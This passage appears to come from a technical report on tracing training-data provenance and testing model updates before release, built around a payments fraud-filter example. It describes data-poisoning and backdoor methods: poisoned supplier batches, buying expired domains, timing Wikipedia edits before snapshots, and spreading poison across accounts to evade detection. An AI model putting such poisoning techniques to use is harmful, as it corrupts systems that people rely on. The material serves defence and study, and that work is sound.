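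The company would have fewer options if its records were less complete. If it had merged all its data into one table without batch labels, it could ask the supplier for another copy and try to match the records, but some matches would fail because converting currencies and removing duplicates would have changed the data. If it had not recorded starting weights, the 6 April checkpoint would look clean, and the company might return to a poisoned version. If it knew only the delivery date, it could still return to a checkpoint trained before 4 March, if it had kept one.

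A digest can confirm that a recovered file is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the file from its digest. If the company had deleted both the 2 March checkpoint and the data behind it, it could not recreate that version or reliably remove the batch's effect from the weights of a later one.

### Using origin to find harmful data

In the example the supplier confessed. More often, an operator suspects that something is wrong and doesn't know which source to blame. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use provenance to search for the culprit. Their idea is that attackers usually control only some of the sources, so poisoned records tend to share an origin. The method needs a set of trusted records and works as follows:

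1. Split the untrusted records into groups by origin, such as supplier, device or account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted records.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group for good.
5. Repeat for the next group.

Testing whole groups of records takes far fewer training runs than the earlier practice of testing single records. A group of a hundred may also change a model visibly, while one record barely changes it.

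Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of devices that each contributed data to a simple two-class classifier. When each device supplied ten records and attackers controlled 20% of the devices, a model trained on all the data was right 50% of the time, about as good as guessing. Filtering the data raised accuracy to 75%, compared with 90% for a model trained only on honest data. The older method of testing single records left accuracy at 51%.

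The results varied with the setting, however. When each device supplied 50 records and attackers controlled only 10% of the devices, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The researchers warn that wrongly removing honest groups can do a lot of damage, especially when the groups are large. With 100 records per device, the method stopped helping once attackers controlled half the devices, because both models in each comparison then learned from mostly poisoned data.

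This method takes roughly one training run for each group. If the payments company groups its data by supplier and has 12 suppliers, the 12 extra runs would take a day at two hours each. Grouping by merchant would be more precise, but with 10,000 merchants the runs would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years on a single machine. A company that retrains every Monday has time for only fairly coarse groups.

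The requirement for trusted records is harder to meet. In a test with 1,000 training records, the method needed at least 120 trusted records to help and about 280 to detect almost perfectly. For fraud, the company can trust a record only after the dispute period has passed, so its trusted set would be about four months old and might not include new kinds of fraud.

A variant of this method works without trusted records. It puts half of each group into the training data and half into the test data. When it tests the model trained without a group, it also removes that group from the test data, so that poisoned records don't distort the test of their own source. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned records from the training data alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made them look useful. Removing them from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. Baracaldo and colleagues left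 a fuller evaluation to later work.

Both versions assume that the attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy. Removing the 600 false records in the example, or the data behind a backdoor, would barely change overall accuracy, so the method would probably keep them. An operator could measure something narrower, but would first have to guess the attacker's goal. The method also treats sources as independent, so attackers could weaken it by spreading poisoned data across many accounts.

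A later paper by Microsoft researchers, *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021), moves the defence to an earlier stage. It uses cryptographic checks to protect the integrity of the training data instead of searching the data for poison. This avoids the repeated training runs and the need for trusted test data, and it stops outsiders who tamper with a file on its way to the developer. It would not have stopped the supplier's employee, who altered the records before anyone signed them. The two approaches work against different attackers, so an operator with several outside suppliers has reason to use both.

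### The joint guidance of May 2025

Governments have endorsed much of this. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift.

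On provenance, the agencies recommend that operators:

- keep a signed, append-only record of every change to their data, so that nobody can alter them alone and unnoticed
- sign each dataset on arrival, and have whoever revises it sign the revision
- store a changed record as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one
- verify the database's certificate before each training run, and abort the run and audit the database if the check fails
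- track which data went into which line of models
- consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data.

The agencies also want new data and user feedback to meet the same standards as the original training data, with fresh testing each time. For the payments company, that would mean repeating the checks every Monday.

Most of this is sound, and the rule about aborting a run is useful because it turns a record into a control. The certification is weaker than it looks because it covers only data already known to be compromised, so the supplier could have signed such a certificate in good faith on 4 March.

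Two other recommendations deserve caution. The agencies suggest diluting a small number of poisoned examples with clean data, but Souly and colleagues later found that adding clean data did little to weaken a backdoor in language models. The agencies also suggest that slow changes in performance probably mean drift and abrupt ones probably mean an attack, but a fraudster who builds up a shop's good record over several months would cause a slow change that looks like drift. Provenance is a better clue. If the change disappears when the company leaves out one source, that source is worth investigating, however slowly the change came on.

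### How complete real records are

Public documentation of AI models is patchy. Many developers share models on the website Hugging Face, where a model card describes a model and how its developers made it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a large survey of the site by Liang and colleagues in which only 44.2% of models had a card. The existing cards often departed from established guidelines in structure and content. A developer who hasn't published a card may still have records, but people who download the model don't get them.

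Two laws now require developers to disclose information about their training data. Since August 2025, one of them, the EU AI Act, has required providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to publish a summary of each new model's training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market.

In a January 2026 search, Blankvoort and colleagues found four such summaries, all from smaller developers, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document from Microsoft that lacked the official title. Against a checklist of 242 items, the summary for the Swiss model family Apertus scored 93% for transparency and Microsoft's document scored 33%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

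Even the good summaries left gaps in the models' lineage. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 covered a modified version of an earlier model but gave no details of the earlier one. The Polish model Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a model from Mistral, which had published no summary. Bielik's users could therefore read about the data from the last stage of training, but not about the data used to train the base model.

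All this was before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers now have more reason to publish, so the January count should not be taken to describe current practice.

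California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics they must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, any licences, any personal information, how the data were cleaned, and when they were collected. The law suits adaptive systems in one respect, because developers must post the information again before each substantial update. Retraining counts as a substantial update if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so the law also covers data used in those stages.

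The largest developers have complied, but in very general terms. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative services. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement the most detailed of the three, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identifies a specific dataset. This is partly due to the law itself. Shen and colleagues recount that lawmakers responded to industry objections by requiring only "a high-level summary" of the datasets instead of "a description", and by accepting ranges in place of exact sizes.

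The courts may weaken the law further. xAI argues that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block enforcement in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that the law remained in force.

Neither law would give much help to an operator with a poisoning problem. Lawmakers wrote them mainly for copyright holders, people whose personal data developers might use, and consumers. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it. One limited form of access would let someone check whether a particular document is in the training data and get only a yes or no. An operator who learned that a certain web page was poisoned would need this check, because a high-level summary would not show whether the data included that page.

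Outsiders also have no good way to check what developers disclose. A model may never repeat a document it learned from, and questioning the model cannot reveal whether the people in the data consented. The payments company's filter would fall outside both laws because it is neither a general-purpose nor a generative model, so the company and its suppliers will decide how good its records are.

### Known origin, unknown truth

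Records can prove where data came from without proving that the data are true. NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, the signed labels that show who made an image or other file and how they edited it. They write that the labels give context but do not by themselves let anyone determine whether the content is true. In the supplier's batch, every entry in the record was accurate, but 600 of the payments were false.

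The objection is correct, but it is an argument against relying on provenance alone. A known origin narrows the list of people who could have planted the data. It also lets an operator remove a source's other contributions once one turns out to be false, and it provides the groups that Baracaldo and colleagues' method depends on. These benefits shrink when the origin is vague, as it often is with user feedback, machine-generated data and web pages.

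An operator that collects user feedback knows which account sent a rating, but not who controls the account or whether the rating is sincere. Baracaldo and colleagues treat accounts as a fairly reliable sign of origin, because a fraudster can misreport a card payment but cannot change the account to which it was posted. That holds for bank accounts, which are hard to open in quantity, but accounts for rating a chatbot are often free. Hillel and colleagues showed that an attacker may need only a couple of hundred ratings, and each could come from a different account. Removing one account's ratings would then have no measurable effect. Grouping ratings by network, sign-up date or time of day might work better, but requires the operator to keep more personal data.

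Fast updates make this harder. Nobody could read all the interactions behind each of Cursor's checkpoints, but a developer updating that quickly can still save a digest and a time range for each cycle. If the developer later discovers a campaign of false ratings, it would at least know which checkpoints to distrust.

Machine-generated data can pass on the faults of the model that produced it to any model that learns from it. Batzolis and colleagues also note that models trained repeatedly on model outputs can deteriorate, and that feedback loops can amplify their biases. A useful record would name the exact version of the generating model, along with the prompts and settings. The tracing rule also needs to count a checkpoint as affected if it learned from the outputs of an affected model.

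A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so even a careful developer may be unable to identify the version used. Saving the date of each request narrows the possibilities if the vendor documents its releases. The public summaries are weak on this point too. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the synthetic data section of the SmolLM3 summary lacked a field and had its contents in the wrong place.

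Web pages can change after someone selects them for a dataset and before someone downloads them. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, some on domains whose owners have let them expire. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the content. NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset would cost about $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one collection of 700 million images. Hashes work well against this attack. If whoever compiles the list includes a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the items later can discard those that no longer match.

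Hashes can't reveal poisoning that happened before they were first computed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a snapshot and leave editors no time to correct them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking the snapshots in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. Edits that look valid to a human reader might still get through.

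Pages that a developer gathers directly from the open web are harder still to verify, because no curator has approved a version to compare them with. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A developer who uses it anyway should record the address, collection time and digest of every page. If an attacker is later found to have controlled a site when its pages were collected, the developer can then identify those pages and the checkpoints trained on them.

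## Testing an update before release

Even complete records of the training data cannot show how a candidate will behave, so the payments company also has to test each Monday's candidate against the incumbent. The simplest method is to run both on the same past payments and release the candidate if its average score is higher. But a candidate with a higher average can still do worse than the incumbent on individual cases and on whole groups of customers.

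### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures these flips with the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong ÷ all cases tested

A positive flip is a case that the candidate corrects. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a small improvement could come from a few corrections and no new errors, or from many of both.

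Suppose the company tests a candidate on 10,000 past payments, half of them fraudulent.

| Group | Payments | Incumbent right | Candidate right | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shops | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 8,370 (93%) | 450 | 180 (2%) |
| Small shops | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 830 (83%) | 30 | 100 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,200 (92%) | 480 | 280 (2.8%) |

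Overall accuracy rises by two points, but accuracy for small shops falls by seven. Small shops make up only a tenth of the test, so their losses lower the average by 0.7 points, while the gains at large shops raise it by 2.7.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes that the negative flip rate can't exceed the candidate's error rate, which makes it hard to compare candidates with different error rates. Dividing the negative flip rate by the candidate's error rate gives the share of the candidate's errors that the update introduced. In the example, this is 280 of 800 errors (35%) overall and 100 of 170 (59%) at small shops.

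Updates to commercial models can also introduce errors even when overall performance improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored better overall than version 3.1, but wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right (the regression rate). Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so an operator can't rely on someone else's test of the same update. Going back to an old version can cause regressions too. The move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while the reverse move lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct answers.

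*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives an example from a set of school maths problems. A dance teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, counted one class per weekday instead of five and answered $2,925. As the paper's title indicates, there is no general way to predict which cases will regress, so operators have to run both versions and compare their answers.

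An update can also make a system easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the updated version fails on a manipulated input that the current version withstood. For instance, the updated version might miss a fraudster who splits one large purchase into several small ones, even though the current version catches this. A test on ordinary payments would not reveal the problem. The company should therefore keep the attacks that earlier versions withstood and try them on every update.

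### The non-inferiority test

Any test on a sample of payments has some error, so a candidate that scores slightly higher could really be slightly worse. A non-inferiority test takes this into account. Before testing, the company chooses a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. It then releases the candidate only if

(candidate's accuracy − incumbent's accuracy) − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

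The left side is the lower confidence bound on the difference. The factor of 1.645 gives 95% confidence, so a candidate whose true loss is as large as the margin would pass only about 5% of the time.

Both models score the same payments, so any payment that both get right or both get wrong cancels out. If a share *f* of payments flip between right and wrong, the true difference is *D* and the test has *n* payments, the standard error is √((*f* − *D*²)/*n*). In the example, 7.6% of payments flip and the standard error is 0.27 points. This puts the lower bound at about +1.5 points, so the candidate easily passes a test with a 2-point margin. For small shops the lower bound is −8.8 points, so the candidate fails.

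A common mistake is to release an update whenever the test finds no significant harm. This rule blocks a candidate only if the *upper* confidence bound lies below the negative margin, so a company can get more updates approved by testing them less. Suppose the company had tested just 100 payments at small shops and found ten negative flips and three positive ones. The estimated loss is still 7 points, but the bounds are now −12.8 and −1.2. The mistaken rule approves the candidate because the true loss could be as small as 1.2 points, which is within the margin. The non-inferiority test blocks it because the loss could also be as large as 12.8 points.

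*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates how often each rule releases a harmful candidate. The candidate was 2.2 points worse in one group, just over the 2-point margin, and better in all the others. Each group had 512 test cases. The table shows how often each rule released the candidate in 20,000 trials.

| Release the candidate if | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
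|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated loss is within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant harm appears | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| It is non-inferior in every group | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The mistaken rule gets worse as the number of groups grows. To avoid false alarms, testers who check many groups for harm usually require stronger evidence in each one, which makes real harm harder to detect.

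The company also needs separate tests for the share of fraud caught and the share of legitimate payments approved. Fraud is so rare that a filter that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate on ordinary traffic and would pass a test of overall accuracy by 2 points.

Both tests need labels, meaning the correct answer for each payment, and these can take months to arrive. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to use fewer. If the two models disagree on at most 1% of payments, the candidate can be at most 1 percentage point less accurate, whatever the right answers are. The company can measure the disagreement rate without labels in a shadow run, where the candidate scores live payments but its decisions have no effect. If the models disagree more often, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements.

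In more than 14,000 replayed tests, this method cleared 56% of harmless updates without labels. Tests that did need labels used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the labels were spread over all traffic. The savings are smaller for fraud detection than these figures suggest, because an update could let through every fraudulent payment by changing only 0.1% of decisions. The guarantee does not cover open-ended answers that a person or another model has to judge.

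### Testing each group, with the incumbent as a fallback

Zhang, Wu and Qian recommend a release procedure with five steps:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent, and fix the groups, scores and margins in advance.
2. Use development data to compare as many candidates as needed, then choose one and stop changing it.
3. Run this candidate and the incumbent on the same new cases.
4. Release the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test in every group. Otherwise keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
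5. Record the result, and use separate data to describe how well the released version performs.

If the candidate fails and the developers adjust it, they need to retest it on new data or follow a plan for repeated testing that they set in advance.

The confidence level for each group's test can stay the same however many groups are tested. A candidate that harms a group can be released only if it passes that group's test, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however many other tests it passes. Testing more groups does make a good candidate more likely to fail by chance.

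This can require a lot of data. Under the simplest formula in the paper, a test with a margin of 2 points and about 45,000 cases is guaranteed at least an 80% chance of approving a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. With ten groups, the figure is about 69,000 cases per group. A test that takes into account how rarely the two models differ can use far fewer. If 7.6% of cases flip, as in the example, about 1,200 would be enough for one group, although the 5% error rate is then only approximate.

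Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem in their own experiments. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested updates with only 35 to 37 cases per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every candidate update failed in all five runs, including those from a second experiment in which further training raised average accuracy. Their other evidence comes from simulations, and they don't claim to have shown that the procedure is practical for large language models.

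The payments company could combine its smallest groups, collect test data for longer, or accept a wider margin for them. None of these is ideal, but each is better than leaving small groups out of the test. The company should also count negative flips within each group, because a group's average can stay the same while some of its members get worse results.

### Declared change envelopes

An update can change many decisions without changing average accuracy. For example, training a model on medical questions might also change a tenth of its legal answers, with as many becoming right as becoming wrong. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents a way to measure such side effects.

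Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect. This region is the declared change envelope. Leakage is the share of decisions outside it on which the candidate differs from the incumbent:

leakage = changed decisions outside the envelope ÷ all decisions outside the envelope

Suppose the payments company had declared that the update in the first table would affect only small shops. The update changed 630 of the 9,000 decisions at large shops, so its leakage would be 7%. Most of those changes were improvements, but leakage counts every change outside the declared scope, whether or not it helped. The company can measure leakage without labels by comparing the two models' decisions.

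The developer also publishes a digest of the declaration before training, so that any later edit can be detected. Otherwise the developer could redefine the envelope after training to include whatever changed, and report no leakage. Declaring all possible inputs would also guarantee a report of no leakage, so the report should give the share of traffic inside the envelope.

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of updates on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the updated models mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and counted the option a model ranked highest as its decision. One update trained models on medical questions and another on legal ones. A third taught them to file science and technology news under Business, as a company with its own categories might. Others replaced facts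 or improved mathematical reasoning.

With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and news updates were inside the envelope, where changes were intended. The table gives the leakage for the two main models with ordinary training and with anchoring, the remedy that worked best.

| Update | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, anchored | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, anchored |
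|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

An update can change many individual decisions while barely changing average accuracy. After the ordinary medical and legal updates, 7% to 13% of decisions outside the envelope switched between right and wrong, but accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points. In ten publicly available fine-tuned models, 6% to 14% of decisions changed, and accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points.

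The news figures partly reflect a flaw in the training data. Business was always option C and science and technology always option D, so the models learned to favour the letter C on unrelated questions too. Shuffling the options reduced leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama. Anchoring then reduced it to 1.8% and 2.8%. This further reduction is a fairer measure of anchoring's effect than the figures in the table.

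Updates that moved the model's probabilities further on inputs outside the envelope tended to have more leakage. Usama and Qadir measured this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Across the 256 variants, the rank correlation between KL divergence and leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean both ranked the variants in the same order.

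Let *g* be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its first and second choices. An update must close this gap to change the decision, so the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) must be at least *g*/2. This distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so the KL divergence must be at least *g*²/2.

An update is most likely to change close decisions. If the incumbent gives its first choice a probability of 60% and its second 20%, the decision can change only if the KL divergence is at least 0.08. If the probabilities are 45% and 40%, a divergence of 0.00125 may be enough.

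Anchoring acts on this directly. The developer collects unlabelled questions from ordinary traffic and adds a penalty during training whenever the model's probabilities on them move away from the incumbent's:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence on the ordinary questions

A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Raising β from 1, the value used in the table, to 10 reduced leakage from the medical update to 1.4% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama.

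Other remedies either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Training less and mixing in examples of the incumbent's answers did not reduce leakage enough. Blending the new weights with the old ones reduced leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5% at best, but cut the intended change in news filing from 83 points to between 36 and 45. A strong penalty on the training questions nearly cancelled the news update, because it held the model back on the questions where it was supposed to change.

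Anchored training raised Qwen's accuracy on medical questions by 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for ordinary training. The ordinary questions used for anchoring have to be in the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect, although their topic is less important. Anchoring worked poorly on Mistral, and it also worked poorly when the developers retrained all of a model's weights in large steps.

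An update can have low average leakage and still cause a large change in one group. One anchored update that inserted false facts had only 5.3% leakage on Qwen, but changed about 90% of the answers to a set of questions about related facts. Similarly, a poisoned fraud filter could treat every payment at three shops differently and still have very low overall leakage. The company should therefore test important groups separately instead of taking low leakage as proof that an update is safe.

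The method failed on open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 chat prompts and asked another model whether the substance of each answer had changed. Even without an update, 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's changed when the computer processed a different number of requests together. Changing that number slightly alters the arithmetic, and the differences can grow over a long answer. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of answers and anchored ones changed 23% to 40%, so the method could not show that leakage was below even 10% for any variant.

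The other model may also have misjudged some answers, since nobody checked its judgments against people's. For now, the payments company could use this method on the fraud filter's decisions and on its support chatbot's clear decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, but not on the chatbot's full conversations.

### How many cases a leakage test needs

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no changes. If the true leakage were 5%, the chance of seeing no change in *n* randomly chosen cases would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so if the operator tests 59 cases and finds no change, they can be 95% confident that leakage is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, they need 299 cases without a change, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%.

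Each change found raises the number of cases required. For the 5% limit, an operator who finds one change needs 93 cases in total, and one who finds two needs 124. Even a perfectly contained update may be unable to meet the 1% limit. In the multiple-choice tests, 0.7% of Qwen 7B's decisions changed when only the number of requests processed together varied. That rate would produce about two changes in 299 cases.

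The operator also has to decide the number of cases beforehand, because checking the results every few cases and stopping as soon as they look good enough gives an update many chances to pass by luck. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, checking every five cases wrongly cleared 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit, instead of the intended 5%.

Sequential tests let an operator check the results at any time. With a limit of 2% and no changes found, a fixed test needs 149 cases, while the better of two sequential tests needs 172. The 23 extra cases are worth running because the operator can stop a bad update early.

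### Reusing one test set

If a company releases an update every week and uses the same test cases each time, the test becomes less reliable, even if nobody trains on those cases. Among many candidate updates, some will do well on a particular set of cases by luck, and developers who see the results will tend to keep whichever updates scored well.

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing on its own. But when the developer tested all of them and could release any that passed, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates, so that each had at most a 0.05% chance of passing, reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing only that one also kept the error rate near its target.

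The correction becomes impractical over a long series of updates. Each decision determines which model the next candidate has to beat, and Usama and Qadir show that the test therefore has to allow for every possible history of decisions. Even with only one candidate a week, which is either released or rejected, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible histories after ten weeks. The permitted error in week ten would have to be divided by that number.

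Using new test cases each week avoids this problem. The payments company receives plenty of new payments, but it has to wait months for reliable fraud labels. It could set aside each month's payments and use them for one release decision once the labels arrive. To make weekly decisions, it would have to split each month's payments into smaller sets and accept less precise tests. Comparisons that don't need labels, such as leakage, can use the current week's payments.

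Even when each update is tested on new data, a small risk of error on each release adds up over a year. Balachandran's method sets a total error limit for the series of updates and divides it among them.

### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss, and over repeated updates these losses can add up to a large one. Suppose the original fraud filter is 90% accurate and each of ten updates lowers its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The test allows a loss of 2 points and is large enough to measure these differences precisely. Each update will pass if it is compared only with the version before it, but the final filter will be 75% accurate.

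| Version | Accuracy | Compared with predecessor | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 88.5% | −1.5, passes | −1.5, passes |
| Update 2 | 87.0% | −1.5, passes | −3.0, fails |
| Update 3 | 85.5% | −1.5, passes | −4.5, fails |
| Update 10 | 75.0% | −1.5, passes | −15.0, fails |

If the company compares each update only with its predecessor, all ten pass and accuracy falls by a total of 15 points. If it compares each update with the original instead, it rejects the second one and accuracy stays at 88.5%.

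Approved drugs can gradually get worse if each new one only has to be nearly as good as the last, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software, which is much easier to change than a drug. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

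In one simulation, each proposed update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the next update did the reverse. An update was acceptable if neither measure was more than 5 points worse than in the version used for comparison. When updates were compared only with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When updates were compared with the original, both stayed at about 78%.

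But the original can also be too low a standard. In another simulation, the first version scored only 70% on both measures. Updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The policy that compared them with the original approved more than 40 versions and ended at 75%, because even an update much worse than the previous one still beat the original. The policy that compared them with the latest approved version ended at about 80%.

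Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far and limit the total number of wrong approvals. With this method, the first simulation ended at 78% and the second at 80%, but good updates were slowed down. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to beat the latest version. The researchers acknowledge that their approach cannot limit errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that experts could fully review the system every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

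These results assume that patients stay broadly the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, the strict policy averaged 69% sensitivity, while never updating would have given 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a policy that becomes more or less cautious as results come in. The policy can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, when no version is reliable enough.

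For the fraud filter, declining to decide would mean sending the payment to a person. If conditions change gradually, Feng's policy keeps the average loss below the penalty for declining plus a small margin. But the policy needs correct labels for each new batch of data, so slow fraud reports would weaken it.

Drift also affects the comparison with the original. By December, January's filter may be doing badly on new kinds of fraud, so a poor candidate could match it. The company should run the old versions on current payments and set a minimum performance for every release.

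Leakage also accumulates across updates. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates and counted the decisions that had changed outside all four envelopes. The total was 19.0% for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama with ordinary training, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with anchoring. Their guarantee is the sum of the limits for each update, so with a 5% limit it reaches 100% and becomes meaningless after about 20 updates. A company that updates weekly would reach that point in less than five months.

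### Provable limits on updates

A developer can restrict the weights that training can produce, instead of testing each candidate afterward. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate a region around the current model's weights in which every model meets a chosen standard on the old task. Any update that stays inside this region meets the standard, whatever data or training method produced it.

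The method gives each weight a range of permitted values. For example, if a payment has a feature with the value 3 and the feature's weight can be between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature adds between 1.2 and 1.8 to the next calculation. The method carries these ranges through the whole network to find the lowest possible accuracy. It widens the weight ranges as far as it can while keeping this accuracy above the standard. If a later update pushes a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

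The developer calculates the minimum accuracy from a sample of cases, so the standard needs a safety allowance. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the developer would need a calculated minimum of at least 91.2%.

This guarantee is attractive for a system that changes often because it holds even if an attacker chose the new training data. Poisoned data could not push average accuracy on the old task below the standard, but it could still add a backdoor.

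The drawback is that the model may not be able to learn enough. In one test, a small network learned to recognise some handwritten digits and then had to learn others. With the basic method, it reached only 20% accuracy on the new task. This rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the new task to decide which weights could change. A fraud team couldn't do this for next month's fraud because it won't have samples in advance.

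Large models are also a problem because the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer, making the worst case look much worse than anything likely to happen. To keep the guarantee, the method may have to hold the early layers almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for hate-speech detection and for sentiment analysis in several languages, but they updated only a final layer on top of frozen large models.

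The payments company could use a similar arrangement if its filter had a fixed main part and a small final layer that the company retrained each week. The guarantee would cover performance on the kinds of payments used to calculate it. As fraud changed, the company would need to recalculate the permitted region with newer payments and still test how well each candidate catches new fraud.

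## Releasing an update in stages and reversing it

A candidate that passes every offline test can still fail in service, because test cases never quite match live traffic. Operators therefore start with a small share of the traffic and widen the release only while the measurements hold. The payments company could spread the release of each Monday's candidate over a week:

| Stage | Payments the candidate decides | What the company measures | What stops the release |
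|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run (Monday) | None | Response time, crashes, disagreements with the incumbent | Decisions slower than 100 milliseconds, or more disagreements than expected |
| Canary release (Tuesday) | 5% | Share of payments blocked, complaints, abandoned purchases | Any measure worse than the incumbent's by more than a set margin |
| Waiting period (Wednesday, Thursday) | 5% | The same, by hour and by customer group | The same, in any important group |
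| Wider release (Friday) | 25%, then 50%, then 95% | The same, plus the load on the servers | The same, or rising response times |
| Continued monitoring | 95% | Shifts in incoming payments; confirmed fraud, as reports arrive | Evidence that the update caused the harm, which leads to a rollback |

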